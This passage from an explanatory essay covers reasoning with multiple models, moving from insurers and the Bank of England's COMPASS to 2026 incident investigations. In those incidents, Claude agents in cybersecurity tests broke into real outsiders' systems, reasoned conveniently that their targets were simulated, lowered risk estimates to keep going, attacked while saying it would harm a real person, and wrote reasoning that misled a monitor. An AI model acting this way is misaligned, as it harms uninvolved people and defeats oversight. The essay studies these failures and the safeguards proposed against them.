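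The confidence approach is a proposal, and an example with invented forecasts can't show that insurers would do better with it. Bradley cites growing evidence that insurers charge more when forecasts are uncertain, and some evidence that they are reluctant to offer cover at all. But he finds little evidence that they model this uncertainty explicitly or have procedures for managing it, apart from averaging.

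### A central bank with more than fifty models

The Bank of England began using its main economic model, COMPASS, in 2011. Its economists supplement COMPASS with more than fifty other models, according to *Multi-Model Reasoning in Economics* (Jhun, 2023), which relies mostly on a detailed account that Bank economists published in 2013. The economists keep COMPASS simple on purpose, which makes its faults easier to spot and its forecasts easier to explain to the committee that sets interest rates.

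COMPASS has no banks in it, so it can't directly represent a credit crunch, in which borrowing costs households and firms much more than the official interest rate. Another model, by the economists Gertler and Karadi, does include banks but leaves out other things that COMPASS covers. The Bank's economists combined the two as follows:

1. They simulated a shock to the banks in the Gertler–Karadi model and recorded how consumption changed.
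2. They looked for something in COMPASS that could have the same effect, and chose the "risk premium", an extra cost of borrowing.
3. Their software worked backwards to find the values of the risk premium that would reproduce the recorded change in consumption.
4. They ran COMPASS with those values.

This resembles chunk and permeate, because the path of consumption passes from one model to the other but the explanation in terms of banks does not. COMPASS then behaves as if it had banks, although its consumption falls for a different reason. The reservoir operator could do the same by finding how much extra rain S needs to predict the river level that P predicts for saturated soil. The adjusted S might forecast the river well, but the operator could not use it to check the reservoir's earth banks, because it would represent wet ground as extra rain.

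According to Jhun, the second step has no set procedure, and economists use their judgement. The third step also needs care, because the software could find a risk premium to match a consumption path that somebody merely preferred. The path should come from another model before anyone adjusts COMPASS.

The Bank also has models that forecast the same quantities as COMPASS and can contradict it. Economists use them to check the main forecast and challenge the judgements behind it. For example, they may compare the forecast with a weighted average of many statistical models. If the two differ, the economists know to look again, but not which is wrong. Jhun's main example shows the Bank filling a gap in COMPASS, so it is better evidence of how the Bank borrows from a second model than of how it settles an outright contradiction.

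### AI agents that misjudged whether their surroundings were real

In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July and September 2026, AI agents misjudged whether the systems they were attacking were part of an exercise. The agents were Claude models taking cybersecurity tests in which they had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's computers. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet, and all four models broke into systems that belonged to outsiders.

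Each model could have inferred either that everything it could reach was part of the exercise or that some of it was real and belonged to other people. The first interpretation had some support, because part of the environment was simulated and the instructions ruled out an internet connection. But Anthropic concluded that most of the evidence pointed to the real internet, and that the models' reasoning favoured whichever interpretation let them continue.

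The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs following only about 1% of its actions.

This gap does not prove bias, because the copies did not have the original instructions. Someone with good reason to believe they are in a simulation should treat one realistic detail as weak evidence against it, but weak evidence adds up. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that its surroundings are simulated, and each new observation is twice as likely if they are real. After ten independent observations, it should be about 91% sure that they are real. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. The calculation doesn't apply exactly, because a perfect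 replica of the internet would explain every observation, and another model, an internal research model, settled on that explanation. However, a hypothesis that can explain anything is a poor basis for a decision that could harm someone.

Replays of the incident provide better evidence of convenient reasoning. Anthropic restarted from a point just before Mythos 5 committed to a harmful plan and added evidence that its surroundings were real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without the added evidence. If its decision had depended on a conflict between two world models, changing its view of that conflict should have changed what it did.

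The other incidents fit this description less well. The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, drew the wrong conclusion, and stopped attacking one company when it recognised the company's name. This looks more like a real conflict between world models, with the agent biased in judging between them. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted that its target was a real company but assumed it had agreed to take part. In replays, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. This fell to 23% when the company's system displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the operator forbade it. Opus 4.7 was therefore mistaken about permission, and more evidence that the company was real made no difference.

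Anthropic could not identify a single cause of the biased reasoning, and found no proof that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was dishonest. Anthropic is also reporting on its own models, although it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

### Doing only what is acceptable under both models

One possible safeguard is a rule that the agent may do only what is acceptable under both models. Breaking into an unknown system is acceptable if the system is part of the exercise, but not if it belongs to a stranger, so the rule forbids it. Attacking the assigned target is acceptable either way, and so is stopping. An agent that followed the rule would not have needed to know whether the internet was real.

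In five places, Mythos 5 noted that its next step would work whether its surroundings were real or simulated. This sounds like the rule but is very different, because it tests whether the step would be effective under both models rather than whether it would be acceptable.

The rule would probably have failed if the agent had been allowed to drop a world model it considered unlikely. In one follow-up test, Mythos 5 agreed that it would not take a certain step against a real target, and estimated a 5% chance that the target was real. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered its estimate to 1–2%. More generally, when Anthropic challenged Mythos 5 after it had admitted some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time. If an operator had exempted risks below 3%, Mythos 5 would have had a reason to lower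 its estimate.

The agent also has to consider the right world models. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 about the company, Opus 4.7 put the probability that the company was unrelated to the exercise at 25% on average. Applying the rule to that possibility would have stopped the attack. But an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the AI model in the fourth incident, hardly ever considered that its targets might be unrelated to the exercise. The operator therefore has to write the list of world models and always include "this belongs to someone who has not agreed".

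The agent must also have an acceptable option. The early version of Opus 4.6 had made its own target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a clear way to quit without penalty, the model always quit within four turns of losing its original target.

Nobody tested the rule in these incidents. In the closest experiment, Mythos 5 received a reminder that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time after three more turns. A rule given only in the instructions may lose its effect in the same way, so it would be safer to enforce it with a program the agent does not control.

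### The overseer's two pictures of a model

People who oversee an AI agent have their own world model, which includes predictions of what the agent will do. They can base those predictions on what the agent says or on how it behaves, and in a second investigation an agent's statements did not match its behavior.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, also ran cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that testers had deliberately enabled internet access and switched off the usual cyber safeguards, and that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it tried to tamper with a real person's software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. UK AISI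 had earlier said it saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the full results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model had been continuing its task from a summary of earlier work. They added to this summary up to 16 statements indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it about its situation.

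With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But with all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. (If the true rate were below 89%, 25 out of 25 would have had less than a 5% chance.) When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section explicitly ordering the model not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

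In Anthropic's replays, one unambiguous line was enough to stop Mythos 5 from following its original plan. That line appeared in the latest result the model had received, whereas Järviniemi and colleagues put their statements in a summary of earlier work. The placement could explain the difference in results, since reminders had more effect when they were recent. However, the two tests also replayed different incidents at different stages of an attack.

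Järviniemi and colleagues compared seven models. Six often attacked in conditions where they said an attack would harm a real person, and the seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends partly on the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in three models.

An overseer who assumes that the model acts on its stated judgement will predict that it stops, while one who relies on its past behaviour will predict that it continues. These predictions contradict each other, although the judgement "this would harm someone" does not strictly contradict going ahead, since people sometimes do things they know to be harmful. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over better to answering direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not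 test this without details of the training.

An overseer can use the two pictures for different purposes, taking the model's answers as evidence of what it can recognise and its behaviour as evidence of what it will do. Averaging them would make little sense here. When deciding how much freedom to give the model, it is safer to require both pictures to be favourable, so that good answers do not excuse bad behaviour.

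Judging models by their behaviour also has a weakness, because they may act differently when they suspect a test. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to outsiders in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, and Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Claude models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement would remain in ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, stated in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated, and it might be more careful if it believed they were real.

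### What an overseer can require

An overseer can require the agent to record which world model supported each action and what the other one predicted. Such a record would have made it easy to see that Mythos 5 had dismissed the possibility of real victims. There is good evidence that records help people understand an incident afterwards, since both investigations relied heavily on the AI models' written reasoning. But that reasoning can mislead a monitor meant to catch an incident as it happens. Anthropic later gave the Mythos 5 run to an automated monitor that it had not used at the time. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning persuaded it that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. An overseer should therefore check the actions first without the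 agent's explanation, and should require the agent to record the predictions before it acts.

Evidence also supports testing agents in situations where their models differ. The replays revealed a gap between what the agents said and what they did that neither questions nor ordinary tasks would have shown alone. Anthropic's pre-release tests had missed the problem partly because none of its cybersecurity exercises combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. For the reservoir, such a test would use simulated nights when P predicts a flood and S does not, because nights when they agree don't show how the agent chooses between them.

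The agent should not be the only judge of such evidence. The internal research model tested its surroundings but counted only 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, while a separate copy counted 66%. Asking a fresh copy to read the evidence might catch convenient reasoning with little extra effort. Anthropic used the comparison only to study past incidents, and before relying on it, an operator would have to measure how often a fresh copy mistakes a simulation for reality.

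The evidence for the remaining requirement, approval for irreversible actions, is indirect and uneven. Anthropic ran the incidents through a program that blocks dangerous actions in one of its products and refers repeated blocks to the user. The program would have blocked 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run and 55% in the Opus 4.7 run, but only 7% in the research model's run, which looked more like an ordinary exercise. In a few replays, Mythos 5 often tried similar actions after a block, while Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company. Newer monitors for detecting agents that leave their test environment caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built them after learning of the incidents. None of this tests whether a person asked for approval would make the right decision, and a person who read only the agent's reasons could be misled just as the monitor was.

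An approval rule also needs a default for when nobody answers. A program that blocks a break-in can safely leave things as they are, but a reservoir agent that keeps the gates closed while it waits for an engineer is in effect holding the water. The operator could set a time limit after which the agent releases some of the water.
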